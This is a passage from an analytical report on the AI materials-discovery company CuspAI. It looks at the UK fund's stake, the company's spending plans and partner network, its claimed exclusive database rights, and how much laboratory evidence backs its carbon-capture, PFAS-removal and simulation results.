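The best defence of the stake is probably that Sovereign AI bought its shares on market terms rather than handing out a subsidy. If CuspAI does well, the public makes money, and it doesn't matter much whether the company needed the investment. Wise has said that one of the main criteria is the potential to be "a huge commercial success". But this defence undermines the other half of the government's case, because the companies most likely to produce a return are often those that private investors would have funded anyway, and public money then changes very little. The fund can aim for returns or for companies that would otherwise struggle. One company will sometimes meet both aims, but CuspAI looks much more like an investment for returns.

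Later, in November, the fund invested in Agon, a defence AI company raising $70m. The same £10m would have been nearly a fifth of that round, enough to affect whether it closed and on what terms. Lux Capital and Northzone, private investors that both backed CuspAI, also invested in Agon.

The government's stake would probably do little to keep CuspAI in Britain, because a shareholder with half a percent normally can't block a sale or a move abroad and has little influence over where the company hires. The government can already block acquisitions on national security grounds under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, without owning any shares. AI and advanced materials are both among the sectors where buyers have to notify it in advance.

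The supercomputers, visas and public contracts may be worth more to CuspAI than the cash, and they could give it practical reasons to keep research in Cambridge. But Sovereign AI can offer computing without buying shares, as it has done for six other companies. Its notice about CuspAI mentions only the investment, so it's unclear whether the company gets any of the other support. Still, £10m is a small sum for a fund of this size, and the stake might bring a modest benefit by helping to build a relationship and making it easier for ministers to talk to CuspAI if it ever thought about leaving.

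The criticism about openness is harder to answer. Investors often keep the amount they invest private because it would reveal the price they paid, but CuspAI has published its valuation, so the amount would reveal little beyond how much the taxpayer spent. Wraight (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*, reported that the state's contribution to the later Agon round was also undisclosed.

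Sovereign AI is connected to one of CuspAI's earlier investors through Suzanne Ashman, who became the fund's managing partner in May 2026 and was previously a general partner at the venture firm LocalGlobe (Sovereign AI, 2026). LocalGlobe took part in CuspAI's Series A, as Quested reported, and its parent group, Phoenix Court, invested again in the Series B. There is no evidence that this connection influenced the fund's decision, and such connections are hard to avoid in a country with few large venture firms. People who leave a venture firm often keep a share of the profits from its older funds, and the usual safeguard is to declare the interest and stay out of the decision. When Ashman joined, the fund published *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), which describes a five-stage recruitment with more than 60 candidates, in which ministers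 took no part.

The size of the government's investment may still become public. British private companies must confirm their details with Companies House at least once a year and, if their shareholders have changed, list each shareholder and the number of shares they hold. CuspAI's next confirmation should be due by late March 2027, if it has kept its original dates. If the fund holds the shares in its own name, anyone could then work out the amount by multiplying the number of shares by the price on the form for the July share issue.

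## What will the money pay for?

Edwards told Bloomberg, in a story The Star reprinted, that much of the $450m will support laboratories with partners in Cambridge, Singapore and the San Francisco Bay Area. CuspAI also plans to expand in the United States, Asia-Pacific and Europe, according to Vestbee's *CuspAI raises $450M Series B* (2026). The company hasn't published a budget, so "much" could mean anything from a third to nearly all of the money.

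### Laboratories, people and computing

CuspAI will spend some of the money on laboratories. It originally expected its commercial partners to make and test the compounds, but now it will pay for some of that work itself.

The likely reason is that software can propose candidates far faster than anyone can test them. The University of Cambridge notes that researchers evaluate most generative models only with computer simulations, so many predicted materials never reach a laboratory. A company with more laboratory time finds its mistakes sooner. It isn't clear whether CuspAI will own equipment, rent time on its partners' machines or pay for staff at its partners' sites. Renting would be cheaper, but CuspAI might have to wait for access.

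Salaries probably won't use up the round. If the $450m has to last three years, CuspAI can spend $150m a year. A staff of 200 costing $300,000 each, including overheads, would take $60m of that, and the company had only about 30 employees in September 2025. The timescale, future headcount and staff costs are guesses, but even very fast hiring would leave a lot for laboratories and computing.

Edwards also said that 80% of this year's research effort would go towards discovering materials, and the rest will presumably go towards improving the software. Sovereign AI says the round will fund developing the platform, expanding research and bringing the technology into industry, which could include almost anything CuspAI might do.

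### From carbon capture to chips

In September 2025, Edwards told Fortune (2025) only that CuspAI was looking at partnerships in the semiconductor industry. By July 2026, chip materials had replaced carbon capture and water treatment as its main commercial focus.

Edwards cites demand from chipmakers' suppliers as a reason for the change, but other reasons are plausible too. CuspAI's early carbon-capture materials did no better than commercial ones, and few customers will pay to capture carbon dioxide without a subsidy or a carbon price. Chipmakers have plenty of money and urgently need to produce more.

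The AI Materials Foundry's membership fits the new focus. At least 13 of its 31 founding partners design or make chips, or mainly supply equipment or materials to companies that do. They include Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research, three of the largest makers of chip-manufacturing machines.

One aim is to reduce or eliminate the use of ruthenium and iridium in chipmaking. Both are rare metals that mining companies produce mostly as by-products of platinum, largely in South Africa. If demand for ruthenium rises, mining companies can't easily produce more without also mining more platinum.

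CuspAI would be looking for a substitute for ruthenium, which is hard to replace. Chips contain many layers of tiny copper wires, and copper's resistance rises steeply when the wires are only a few tens of atoms wide. Copper also needs a lining to stop its atoms from leaking into the surrounding material, and the lining takes up space. Ruthenium conducts less well in bulk but is less affected by being made very thin, so chipmakers have been developing it to replace copper in the narrowest wires.

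A substitute has to conduct well in a very thin wire, stay in place under a heavy current and be easy for a factory to deposit evenly. It also has to beat molybdenum, a much more common metal that chipmakers are already adopting for some of the same jobs. Simulations of a perfect crystal are only a partial guide, because much of the resistance in a thin wire comes from its surfaces and the boundaries between small grains of metal.

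Edwards didn't specify which uses of iridium CuspAI has in mind. Universal Display Corporation, another founding partner, sells iridium-based light emitters for phone and television screens, so it may also be interested in alternatives.

CuspAI is continuing its earlier work. Its new partnership in Singapore covers carbon capture as well as semiconductors, and Kemira, its water-treatment customer, is a founding partner of the Foundry.

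### The AI Materials Foundry

The Foundry is a network, not a factory. The membership list that North American Clean Energy published has 31 founding partners, 15 laboratories and three data partners, or 49 members in all. Most reports round this to "more than 45". Several members have described what they will bring:

| Member | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Computing infrastructure and help with simulation software |
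| Meta | UMA, an AI model that simulates how atoms interact |
| University of Cambridge | Robotic platforms for making and testing materials |
| A*STAR (Singapore) | Materials expertise and an autonomous laboratory |
| imec (Belgium) | Experimental facilities for chip research and computing expertise |
| Henry Royce Institute (UK) | Expertise, facilities and contacts |
| CCDC and FIZ Karlsruhe | Databases of crystal structures |
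| Wiley | Scientific journal content |

Meta's contribution is valuable but doesn't give CuspAI much of an advantage over competitors, because UMA is open source and they can use it too. How much Nvidia's contribution is worth depends on the price. CuspAI says Nvidia will "provide" the computing but hasn't said whether it will be free, discounted or at the normal rate. If CuspAI pays the normal rate, Nvidia is a supplier, and some of the $450m will go to it.

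Seven of the 15 laboratories are Dutch, which may please Invest-NL, the Dutch state investor in the round. None is in the United States, although the Bay Area is one of the three places where Edwards wants to support laboratories. CuspAI might work with industrial partners in the Bay Area instead, since Applied Materials, Lam Research, AMD and Nvidia are all headquartered there.

Members learn about new methods in AI for science and how to use MIRA, CuspAI's software agent, in their own research. Some seem to expect more. On CuspAI's website, Toshihiko Omote of Mitsui Chemicals writes of "internalizing cutting-edge technologies", and Sumie Segawa of Tokyo Electron believes the Foundry "could disrupt the current business model in the industry".

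Neither CuspAI's announcement nor the members' statements on its website mention a membership fee or a commitment to buy anything. Some members may well pay under private contracts, as Kemira has done for its own project. But a large company risks little by joining a network if membership is free, so the list of members is weak evidence of future sales. Of the 22 statements on the website, only those from Meta, Hyundai and Kemira refer to earlier work with CuspAI. Most of the others describe what members hope will happen.

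### One request, step by step

MIRA is supposed to take a request from a partner and manage the work until a laboratory has tested the result. One of CuspAI's examples is a request for a semiconductor with a target bandgap. The bandgap is the minimum energy an electron needs to break free and carry current. It is about 1.1 electronvolts in silicon, and it determines which colours of light a material can absorb.

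A solar company might want a material to put on top of a silicon cell. Silicon wastes much of the energy in blue and green light, so a second layer with a bandgap of about 1.7 electronvolts could absorb that light more efficiently and let the red and infrared through to the silicon. Oxford PV, a founding partner, already makes these cells with materials called perovskites, which usually contain lead and can break down in damp conditions.

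1. **Specification.** The company asks for a bandgap of 1.7 electronvolts, no lead, stability in heat and damp, and a maximum cost.
2. **Candidates.** Generative models trained on known crystals propose new ones, giving the elements in each and the position of every atom.
3. **Simulation.** A model such as UMA estimates the forces on the atoms, and the software moves them until the forces balance. It can then compare the crystal's energy with that of simpler compounds made from the same elements. If the crystal's energy is much higher, it will tend to fall apart into them. The bandgap depends on the electrons, so MIRA has to predict it separately. CuspAI says the system can run such predictions on millions of candidates.
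4. **Synthesis route.** MIRA plans how to make the best candidates, including the starting chemicals and the conditions, using equipment that laboratories in the network actually have.
5. **Laboratory test.** It sends the work to a laboratory, chosen for its capability, location and capacity. Researchers or robots make the material, check with X-rays that they have the intended crystal, and measure which light it absorbs.
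6. **Feedback.** If the bandgap turns out to be 1.5 electronvolts, the result goes back into the model, which should then make better predictions for similar crystals.

Failed attempts can be useful too. Journals rarely publish recipes that didn't work, so published results contain far too few of them for training a model. If the Foundry's laboratories record their failures carefully, CuspAI could have data that its competitors can't get from the literature.

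The laboratory test will probably take much longer than the steps on a computer. Aron Walsh, CuspAI's chief scientific officer, said in Kakar's *Imperial expert leads science at £2 billion AI materials company CuspAI* that researchers can now design a material and validate it experimentally "within months rather than years". But this validation shows only that a small sample has the right properties. The solar company would still have to find out whether it could coat large panels with the material and whether the panels would last for 25 years outdoors. CuspAI's website lists scaling up to a "production-ready result" as the last stage of its approach, but its description of MIRA's cycle ends with the laboratory.

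### Keeping partners' data apart

Many of the Foundry's members compete with each other. Samsung and Kioxia both make memory chips, for example, and neither would want the other to learn which materials it was testing. Geetika Gupta of Nvidia told Bloomberg that such companies treat a lot of this information as "a secret sauce".

CuspAI's answer is to give each partner a private copy of the Foundry for its data, which is fairly common for business software. But Dina describes the members as pooling their data, laboratories and computing power, and CuspAI has announced that every validated result from Foundry projects will add to its own data advantage.

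It is hard to see how both can be fully true. Samsung's results can't improve the model Kioxia uses if they stay in Samsung's copy. If they improve a shared model, some of what Samsung learned has left its private instance, even if nobody else can read the original files. A competitor might then notice that the model had become unusually good at one class of materials.

CuspAI could compromise by sharing only what a partner allows, such as results on materials the partner has abandoned, or by learning mainly from its projects with universities. It hasn't said publicly which approach it takes. Separating partners' results more strictly would make the Foundry easier to sell to chipmakers, but would weaken the argument that each project improves the system for everyone.

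### Who can train AI on the crystal databases?

CuspAI says it has "exclusive AI training rights" to the main experimental records of materials science, including two databases of crystal structures. SiliconANGLE reports that CuspAI bought the rights, but the price isn't public.

The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), a charity, runs the Cambridge Structural Database (CSD), which covers organic and metal-organic crystals, including the porous frameworks used in carbon capture. The CSD holds over 1.4 million structures, according to CCDC's *1.4 Million Crystal Structures and Beyond*. They come from more than half a million authors in over 110 countries, according to CSA Trust's *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cambridge Structural Database* (2026). The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), from the German non-profit institute FIZ Karlsruhe, covers inorganic crystals, which include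 most of the materials in a chip. The ICSD has therefore become more important to CuspAI as the company has turned towards chips.

Researchers produced nearly all of this data and usually deposited it when they published a paper. Staff at the two organisations check the deposited structures and add information to them. CCDC's *Access Structures Terms of Use* describes unpublished datasets as "held in trust on behalf of journals and individuals".

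The owners have confirmed that they are working with CuspAI, but their statements don't mention exclusivity. FIZ Karlsruhe's *ICSD data provide the basis for a new global AI initiative* (2026) describes the ICSD as one of CuspAI's key sources of experimental data. On CuspAI's website, CCDC's executive director, Suzanna Ward, says the charity is pleased to be a data partner. In Cozier's *CuspAI's ‘AI Materials Foundry’ aims to fix materials discovery bottleneck* (2026), written for the Society of Chemical Industry, the claim of exclusive rights again comes from CuspAI.

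The claim may still be true. Both owners are members of the Foundry and have probably seen the announcement, and the contracts may well be confidential. But the public statements don't make clear what "exclusive" means. CuspAI could be the only organisation in the world that can train AI on the databases, or the only company that can do so to design materials commercially, with universities and drug companies unaffected. The rights might also last for only a few years.

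Academics can still use the CSD for education, teaching and research under the academic licence in CCDC's *Licence Terms*, and anyone can look up individual structures for free. But the standard terms don't let any user, academic or commercial, train or fine-tune an AI model on the data without a separate written agreement. Users may process the data temporarily with an AI system if, among other conditions, the system doesn't learn from it. CCDC notes in its *Licence and Support Agreements* that individual agreements may differ.

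A university group that wants to train a model on the CSD therefore has to ask CCDC for permission. CCDC's contract with CuspAI may prevent it from granting it, and CCDC could clear this up by publishing the scope of the exclusivity. The free service's ban on systematic downloads predates CuspAI and was in place by September 2022.

Crystallographers could reasonably object to a broad exclusive deal. Taxpayers funded much of the research, and researchers shared the results so that other scientists could use them. Many deposited their structures before anyone was training generative models on them, so they could hardly have considered whether one company should get special rights.

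CCDC has to spend all its income for the benefit of science, according to its *About Us* page, and subscriptions help to pay for free deposits and public access. Money from CuspAI could support the same work. But this is a better argument for charging for AI training than for exclusivity, because CCDC could also sell the same rights to several companies. Exclusivity would be easier to defend if CuspAI paid much more than several ordinary customers would have paid together, and if academic researchers could still train their own models.

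The rights are probably less of a barrier to competitors than they sound. The team behind the Materials Project, a public database led by CuspAI's adviser Kristin Persson, used many ICSD structures as starting points for its calculations. Researchers have already trained many models on the results. The Crystallography Open Database offers hundreds of thousands of experimental structures for free. Competitors can also collect structures from published papers, though they would have to do much of the checking themselves.

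The databases also mostly record where atoms are, not how well a material performs in a device. That data helps a model propose realistic crystals, but CuspAI needs laboratory measurements to find out which of them would make a better chip. This is another reason to spend much of the round on such measurements.

CuspAI's agreement with Wiley is more modest. The company has licensed access to materials science content from Wiley and other publishers, and it doesn't describe those licences as exclusive.

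### What has CuspAI delivered since July 2026?

Singapore is the furthest along of the three laboratory locations. CuspAI has a five-year partnership there with A*STAR, the country's main public research agency, and has opened an office to support it and serve other customers in the region. The first discovery project had begun when the partners announced the agreement. They plan to work first on semiconductors, carbon capture and advanced electronics, then on alloys and ceramics for extreme environments.

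A*STAR already had the laboratory, so CuspAI didn't have to build one. The laboratory, which A*STAR describes as the first fully autonomous one in Southeast Asia for metal-organic frameworks, suits CuspAI's original carbon-capture work better than its new business. Chipmakers mostly need thin, very pure films on silicon wafers, which require different equipment, though A*STAR has other facilities and expertise in materials.

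Shijing Sun's team at the University of Cambridge was still developing its robotic platforms when it joined the Foundry. Sun has a separate grant to work with Walsh on testing AI-designed materials in the laboratory, so the university has close links with CuspAI's scientific leadership. CuspAI also hired John Giannandrea, who previously led AI work at Google and Apple, to help part-time with setting up its operations in California. His experience should help with recruitment, but the Californian operation was still only planned at the time of the announcement.

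CuspAI had hired other senior people before the round. Walsh, a professor of materials design at Imperial College London, joined in January 2026 and has kept his university post. Kakar also names two Imperial researchers who have gone to CuspAI, a PhD student and an undergraduate. The company now lists operations in Cambridge, London, Amsterdam, Berlin, Tokyo, Singapore and the United States, so it has carried out the Asian expansion it planned at the time of the Series A.

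Most of this progress came too early for the Series B to have paid for it. By the launch, the Singapore office and the first A*STAR project were in place, and Walsh had been at the company for six months. Better signs of what the new money is paying for would be a working laboratory in California, chip-related equipment in Singapore or Cambridge, and test results from a Foundry project.

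## What has CuspAI's technology shown so far?

CuspAI has shown that its software can propose many new materials and narrow them down with simulations, but it has much less evidence from the laboratory. In its carbon-capture project with Meta, the company made fewer than ten of the materials it had designed, and none performed better than those already on sale. No known product uses a CuspAI material. Edwards told Axios (2026) that turning a virtual design into a physical product is the company's hardest challenge.

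### Four stages

People use the word "discovered" for AI-designed materials at very different stages, so it helps to separate them:

- **Proposed:** a model has produced a structure, which is a list of atoms and their positions.
- **Simulated:** software has estimated how the structure would behave.
- **Made:** a laboratory has produced a sample and measured it.
- **Used:** a company has put the material into a product or an industrial plant.

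Each stage usually costs far more per material than the one before, and most candidates fail somewhere along the way. CuspAI's public results fall into the stages like this:

| Project | Proposed and simulated | Made | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture with Meta | Search of about 300 trillion possible structures, cut to 10 | Fewer than 10 | None |
| SkyVault (carbon capture) | No figures published | Yes, but no number or performance published | None announced |
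| PFAS removal for Kemira | More than 5,000 designs, cut to about 20 | None announced | None |
| OpenDAC 2025 dataset | 53,000 structures, of which 460 went into the dataset | Not an aim of the project | Not an aim of the project |

### Carbon capture with Meta

The project looked for metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals in which carbon-based struts connect metal atoms. A gram of a good MOF can have an internal surface of several thousand square metres, which is why MOFs can hold so much gas. Chemists usually make a MOF by heating a metal salt and the struts in a solvent, where the pieces assemble themselves. They then have to remove the solvent from the pores, and many frameworks collapse in the process.

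According to the Bloomberg story reprinted in The Star, CuspAI built a library of 300 trillion possible MOFs, and its system cut the list to 10. The company managed to make fewer than 10 of those. None outperformed commercial materials, and Edwards said they "weren't state of the art."

This is the most informative public result about the technology because it follows one search through to the laboratory. It would be more informative if it included exactly how many of the ten materials the chemists made. If they made nine, the software is good at proposing materials that can exist but bad at predicting which will perform well, whereas if they made two, it is bad at both.

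The result is also hard to reconcile with the 90% success rate that Edwards projected in March 2025. Edwards didn't define success. But if it meant beating existing materials, and chemists made five of the ten, the chance of all five failing would be about 1 in 100,000 at a 90% success rate, compared with about 73% at the 6% rate that Edwards gave for conventional research. These figures treat the five as independent, which materials from one search are not. Edwards may have meant something easier, such as meeting a customer's specification.

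In CuspAI's defence, this was one of its earliest projects, and the competing materials are good. CALF-20, a MOF that the chemicals company BASF makes for the carbon-capture firm Svante, holds less carbon dioxide than some of its rivals. It succeeded largely because it survives steam and acidic gases and still picks out carbon dioxide from damp gas. A search that mainly selects for strong binding could easily miss a material like that.

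CuspAI also reported a carbon-capture success in *A Year at the Cusp*, its review of 2025. It wrote that in a project called SkyVault, materials went from generative design through synthesis and experimental validation in six months. CuspAI gave no performance figures and didn't say whether SkyVault was part of the work with Meta. The two may well be the same project, since both involve a small company making carbon-capture materials at about the same time. A material can be both "experimentally validated" and "not state of the art" if the experiment confirmed that it absorbs carbon dioxide, but it absorbs less than a commercial product.

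Edwards told Kahn in September 2025 that CuspAI had already shown it could go from a customer's request to a completely novel material meeting the specification within six months. The same distinction applies to this claim, and Edwards didn't name the customer or the material.

### PFAS removal for Kemira

Kemira asked for a material that removes three PFAS compounds (GenX, PFBS and PFOS) from water that contains less than one part per billion of them. At that concentration, almost everything else dissolved in the water outnumbers the PFAS, so the material has to be very selective. Kemira also required it to be stable in water, environmentally compatible, cheap enough and possible to make. Many MOFs don't meet the stability requirement because they fall apart when wet.

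The companies announced the results in May 2026 in a release that Water Online republished as *New AI-Designed Materials Show Promising Potential To Remove 'Forever Chemicals'* (2026). In six months, CuspAI had produced more than 5,000 new designs, with predicted properties for all three compounds, and the partners had picked about 20 of them. The work also identified new chemical groups that might be useful in other absorbent products.

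#### Did one library serve both projects?

The figure of 300 trillion appears in both the Meta and Kemira projects, although their aims differed. It is probably an estimate of how many MOFs are possible, rather than the size of a library that either project had. In the May release, the companies put the whole MOF design space at "hundreds of trillions" of structures. According to INDmoney, an investing site, Welling told the Financial Times that the model searches this space in promising directions, generates selected structures and saves the computationally demanding simulations for the best ones.

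Numbers this large come from multiplying the options for each part of a framework. For example, 1,000 ways of connecting the pieces, 300 metal clusters and a billion combinations of struts would give 300 trillion possible frameworks. (These inputs are made up, but the real calculation probably looks similar.) Nobody could simulate them all, because even at one second each, a single processor would need more than nine million years.

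So the 300 trillion figure is the size of the search space, which would be the same however well the software searched it. The 5,000 designs with property data are a better measure of the work CuspAI did for Kemira.

#### What does "validated" mean?

CuspAI wrote in its July announcement of the AI Materials Foundry, which North American Clean Energy reproduced, that it had delivered "twenty validated novel candidates for further testing and validation". The May release describes the 20 as "selected priority candidates" and doesn't use the word "validated". In that release, Kemira's research head, Sampo Lahtinen, says the teams evaluated every candidate against real industrial requirements.

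The candidates probably passed checks on a computer, not in a laboratory. Water Online (2025) reported that when the partnership began, the companies described its initial focus as "in silico" (digital) development. The May release covers only a "discovery phase", with development and testing to come. If a laboratory had made any of the 20 and found that it worked, the companies would probably have said so.

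Neither company seems to have published a laboratory result since. Lahtinen calls the materials "viable candidates" in a statement on CuspAI's *Join the materials discovery revolution* page, but that isn't a measurement either. The lack of published results is only weak evidence of failure, because making and testing a new MOF can take many months and companies often file patents before they publish.

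A laboratory result would look something like one the US National Science Foundation describes for a different material, cage-shaped molecules built from chemicals called porphyrins. Researchers made the cages and tested them on 38 kinds of PFAS, including GenX. The cages removed 90% of the PFAS from groundwater and 80% from untreated sewage. The tests were small-scale, but the researchers were measuring a material that exists. Kemira would need to know how the new material compares with granular activated carbon, the leading method today, and how long it lasts before it fills up.

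Kemira has seen the full data on all the candidates and has kept working with CuspAI, which is some evidence in the technology's favour. In May the partners were already planning programmes on other kinds of material.

### OpenDAC: how accurate are the simulations?

If most of the evidence is simulated, its value depends on how well the simulations match reality. The best public information on this comes from OpenDAC, a direct air capture project that Meta and Georgia Tech started before CuspAI existed. *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery* (Sriram, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version, which has more than 38 million calculations on about 8,400 MOFs containing carbon dioxide, water or both. CuspAI joined for the second version. *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks* (Sriram, Brabson and colleagues, 2025) describes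 its expansion to nearly 60 million calculations on about 15,000 MOFs, with nitrogen and oxygen added.

The calculations use density functional theory (DFT), a standard way of approximating the quantum mechanics of electrons. DFT is fairly accurate but slow, so researchers train a neural network on DFT results to predict the energy of new arrangements of atoms much faster. The network can closely match DFT and still be wrong about the real world, because DFT itself makes errors.

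Five of the paper's 16 authors worked at CuspAI. They generated new MOFs for the dataset, worked on simulations of gas-filled pores and led the comparison with experiments. People at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University trained the networks, so CuspAI can't take most of the credit for the networks' accuracy.

The table gives the average errors in electronvolts (eV), a unit of energy. UFF is a much older, simpler method with no neural network.

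| Model | Binding energy, compared with DFT | Carbon dioxide uptake, compared with experiment | Nitrogen uptake, compared with experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFF | Not given | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| MACE-DAC | 0.222 | 0.051 | 0.070 |
| UMA-Small | 0.110 | 0.027 | 0.063 |
| UMA-Medium | Not given | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| eSEN, full data | 0.077 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| eSEN, filtered data | 0.080 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

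Compared with DFT, the new eSEN models have an error of 0.077 eV, about half the 0.155 eV of the best model from the 2023 dataset. That is still large for this purpose, since most of the binding energies in the dataset are between 0 and 0.5 eV. At room temperature, an error of 0.077 eV in the energy of a single binding site changes its predicted strength by a factor of about 20.

The comparison with experiments matters more, and its results are mixed. It uses the Henry coefficient, which is how much gas a material takes up per unit of pressure when there is very little gas. For carbon dioxide, UMA-Medium's error amounts to a factor of roughly 1.8, compared with 3.2 for UFF. For nitrogen, UFF did better than all but one of the neural networks. Measurements from different laboratories differ by 0.016 eV for carbon dioxide and 0.009 eV for nitrogen, so the best models are already close to the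 point where nobody could measure an improvement.

This was an easy test, though, because it used one gas at a time and a few well-known MOFs that bind gas weakly and barely change shape. An air-capture material has to work in humid air, but the paper doesn't predict full uptake curves, partly because water molecules cluster and the simulations get stuck.

Flexible materials are harder too. The eSEN model trained on the full data had the lowest error in the main DFT comparison, but on a separate set of 59 MOFs that deform as they absorb gas, it did worse than guessing the average binding energy every time. The version trained on filtered data did considerably better, explaining about half of the variation. A model that does best on one benchmark can therefore be useless for a closely related task, which is a good reason to want laboratory tests early.

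### kUPS: faster simulations

CuspAI's other substantial public contribution is kUPS, a free program for molecular simulations that it developed with Nvidia and released in April 2026. It lets researchers combine different simulation methods and neural networks without writing a new program each time.

CuspAI published two speed tests, both on one modest Nvidia graphics processor (GPU):

- In a simulation of a 114-atom MOF moving over time, kUPS ran 1.8 times as fast as ASE, the standard software for that kind of neural network.
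- In a simulation of carbon dioxide entering and leaving a MOF of 3,078 atoms, it ran 49 times as fast as RASPA, the most widely used program for the job.

The second figure is impressive but overstates the practical advantage, because RASPA ran on a single core of an ordinary processor. A researcher with thousands of MOFs to screen would run a separate simulation on each of a server's dozens of cores, and 49 free cores would roughly match the GPU. CuspAI also didn't compare kUPS with gRASPA, a version of RASPA for GPUs. Its own staff had cited gRASPA in the OpenDAC paper as a faster alternative, though one that is harder to combine with neural networks.

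The speedup is still useful, because a screening job that would keep one core busy for most of a year takes about a week on the GPU. Outsiders can check the numbers, since Gao, Köhler and colleagues (2026) released the *kUPS* code under a licence that allows almost any use. But running a simulation faster doesn't make it more accurate, so kUPS helps CuspAI examine more candidates without making any one prediction more trustworthy.

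### Can chemists make what the models propose?

Edwards told Kahn that CuspAI had developed "synthesis-aware generative AI models", which are more likely to propose materials that chemical companies can make. Coyne considers this CuspAI's main difference from earlier efforts. The ability would be very valuable if real, and it should be easy to demonstrate.

There are three pieces of public evidence, and none of them demonstrates it.

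NEA's figures are the most favourable. Tretikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that 49% of the structures from CuspAI's MOF generator, MOFGEN, were valid, unique and novel, compared with 10% for a Microsoft model and 16% for one from Meta. "Valid" normally means that a structure obeys basic chemical rules. "Unique" means that it differs from the model's other output, and "novel" means that it differs from known materials. A structure can pass all three tests without anyone knowing how to make it. MOFGEN may also have had an easier task, if the other two models place every atom themselves.

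The OpenDAC paper describes such a generator, in which CuspAI's model picks the metal clusters, the struts and the pattern that connects them, and another program assembles them. This avoids many absurd structures from the start. Sriram and colleagues simulated each of 53,000 candidates at room temperature and threw out any that exploded or collapsed. They also checked for overlapping atoms and metals with the wrong number of neighbours, and dropped structures that were too large or had unsuitable pores. About 4,000 were left, from which they chose the 460 that added the most variety.

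These tests all check whether a structure could hold together, which is necessary but not enough to show that it can be made. The methods section doesn't mention a synthesis route, the price of the struts or any attempt to make the materials. That's reasonable for a training dataset, because a network can still learn something about how gas binds from a MOF that can't be made. But without that evidence, the paper can't support the synthesis claim. CuspAI may use stricter filters in its commercial work.

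The Meta project is the only public case in which chemists tried to make the company's designs, and they didn't succeed in making all ten. Even a much better outcome would be weak evidence with so few attempts. If they had made seven of the ten, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 35% and 93%.

A convincing test would be fairly simple. CuspAI could take 50 designs from its synthesis-aware model and 50 from an ordinary one, mix them up, and give them to chemists who don't know which is which. After a fixed amount of laboratory time, it would count how many of each the chemists had made. This might cost a few million dollars, a small part of the $450 million raised.

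### No public results for chips yet

All of the results above concern MOFs, but CuspAI's main commercial focus is now chip materials, so its experience may only partly transfer. A generator that assembles MOFs from ready-made pieces is of little use for finding a metal for very thin wires. But general models such as UMA cover both MOFs and chip materials, and CuspAI can reuse the software that runs and ranks the simulations.

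The company wrote in December 2025 that it had significantly expanded its semiconductor work and would share more in 2026. It has since announced many chip companies as Foundry members but hasn't named a chip material. Its work on catalysts with the Danish company Topsoe and on vehicle materials with Hyundai is at a similar point. eWeek's *CuspAI Raises $450M as AI Materials Discovery Enters Its Validation Phase* (2026) pointed out that the announcement of the Hyundai partnership didn't identify a finished material or include performance results. Customers often insist on secrecy, especially in the chip industry, so CuspAI may have better results that it hasn't made public.

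### How have other AI materials projects done?

CuspAI's record is fairly typical of the field, where large numbers at the simulation stage have tended to shrink in the laboratory.

In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME model had predicted 380,000 stable materials. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the predicted materials were small variations on known ones, and many others contained scarce radioactive elements.

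The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, got further in the same year. Its team reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds predicted by software. A group led by Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop then reanalysed the data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. In many cases, the automated analysis had misidentified the sample. The software had predicted a crystal with two metals in separate positions, but the robots had probably made a known compound in which the same metals are mixed at random.

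Microsoft tested inverse design more directly with MatterGen, a model published in 2025. The researchers asked it for a crystal with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals, and a partner laboratory made one of the suggestions, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. Its measured resistance was 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target, a good result for a first attempt. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that a disordered form of the same compound had been known since 1972 and was in the model's training data. MatterGen may therefore have found a known material with the right property rather than invented a new one.

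A team from Argonne National Laboratory and several universities used generative AI to assemble more than 120,000 candidate MOFs for carbon capture in 30 minutes, according to the University of Chicago's *Argonne scientists use AI to identify new materials for carbon capture*. Simulations narrowed these to six promising ones to explore further, UIC Today's *Researchers generate a carbon capture breakthrough using AI, physics and supercomputers* reported. This process looks much like CuspAI's. Producing a shortlist of MOFs was therefore not unusual even before CuspAI had a product, so any advantage the company has must be in the quality of its list.

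Heather Kulik, a chemical engineer at MIT, and her colleagues had one of the clearer successes, a plastic about four times as tough as a comparable one. StationLM's *Why There Is No "AlphaFold for Materials"* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with Kulik, describes the work. The team used machine learning to choose an iron-containing molecule that links the plastic's chains together. It picked from molecules that chemists had already made and recorded in the Cambridge Structural Database, one of the two crystal databases CuspAI has licensed, so it avoided most of the synthesis problem. CuspAI could do the same. An overlooked known compound may be worth more to a customer who wants a better material soon than a promising new one that nobody can make.

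According to the same summary, Kulik thinks AI helps most when a material has to meet seven or more requirements at once. Kemira's brief has close to that many, as do most industrial briefs.

### Will laboratory feedback fix it?

David Fairen-Jimenez, a professor of molecular engineering at the University of Cambridge, has founded two materials companies and has no role at CuspAI. He told Bloomberg that machine learning has "certainly" sped up the development of new materials and is "super useful". But he said designing materials that radically improve on existing ones is still slow and expensive, and he doesn't believe "there will be some magic coming from machine learning alone".

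CuspAI's general answer to this kind of criticism is that it doesn't rely on machine learning alone. In *A Year at the Cusp*, the founders wrote that experimental results recalibrate the models and help determine which experiments to run next. On this view, the disappointing carbon-capture materials were useful because each one revealed where the software's predictions had gone wrong.

The argument is sound in principle, and Fairen-Jimenez would probably agree with much of it, but it is unclear how much feedback CuspAI has had so far. In *Searching the Space of All Possible Materials*, a Latent Space podcast interview published in February 2026, Welling said that experiments had so far come at the end of the process and that the company was only now moving to high-throughput experiments, which test many materials quickly. This is more modest than the December post's account of a complete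 loop already running with partners.

There is also far more simulated data than experimental data. OpenDAC has nearly 60 million simulated results, while the Meta project produced fewer than ten real materials. Ten measurements can show that a model is badly wrong, but they are usually too few to correct it across a whole class of materials. Hundreds or thousands might be enough, particularly if they include the failures, and the new partner laboratories should help CuspAI get them.

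## How does the round compare with other AI-for-science raises?

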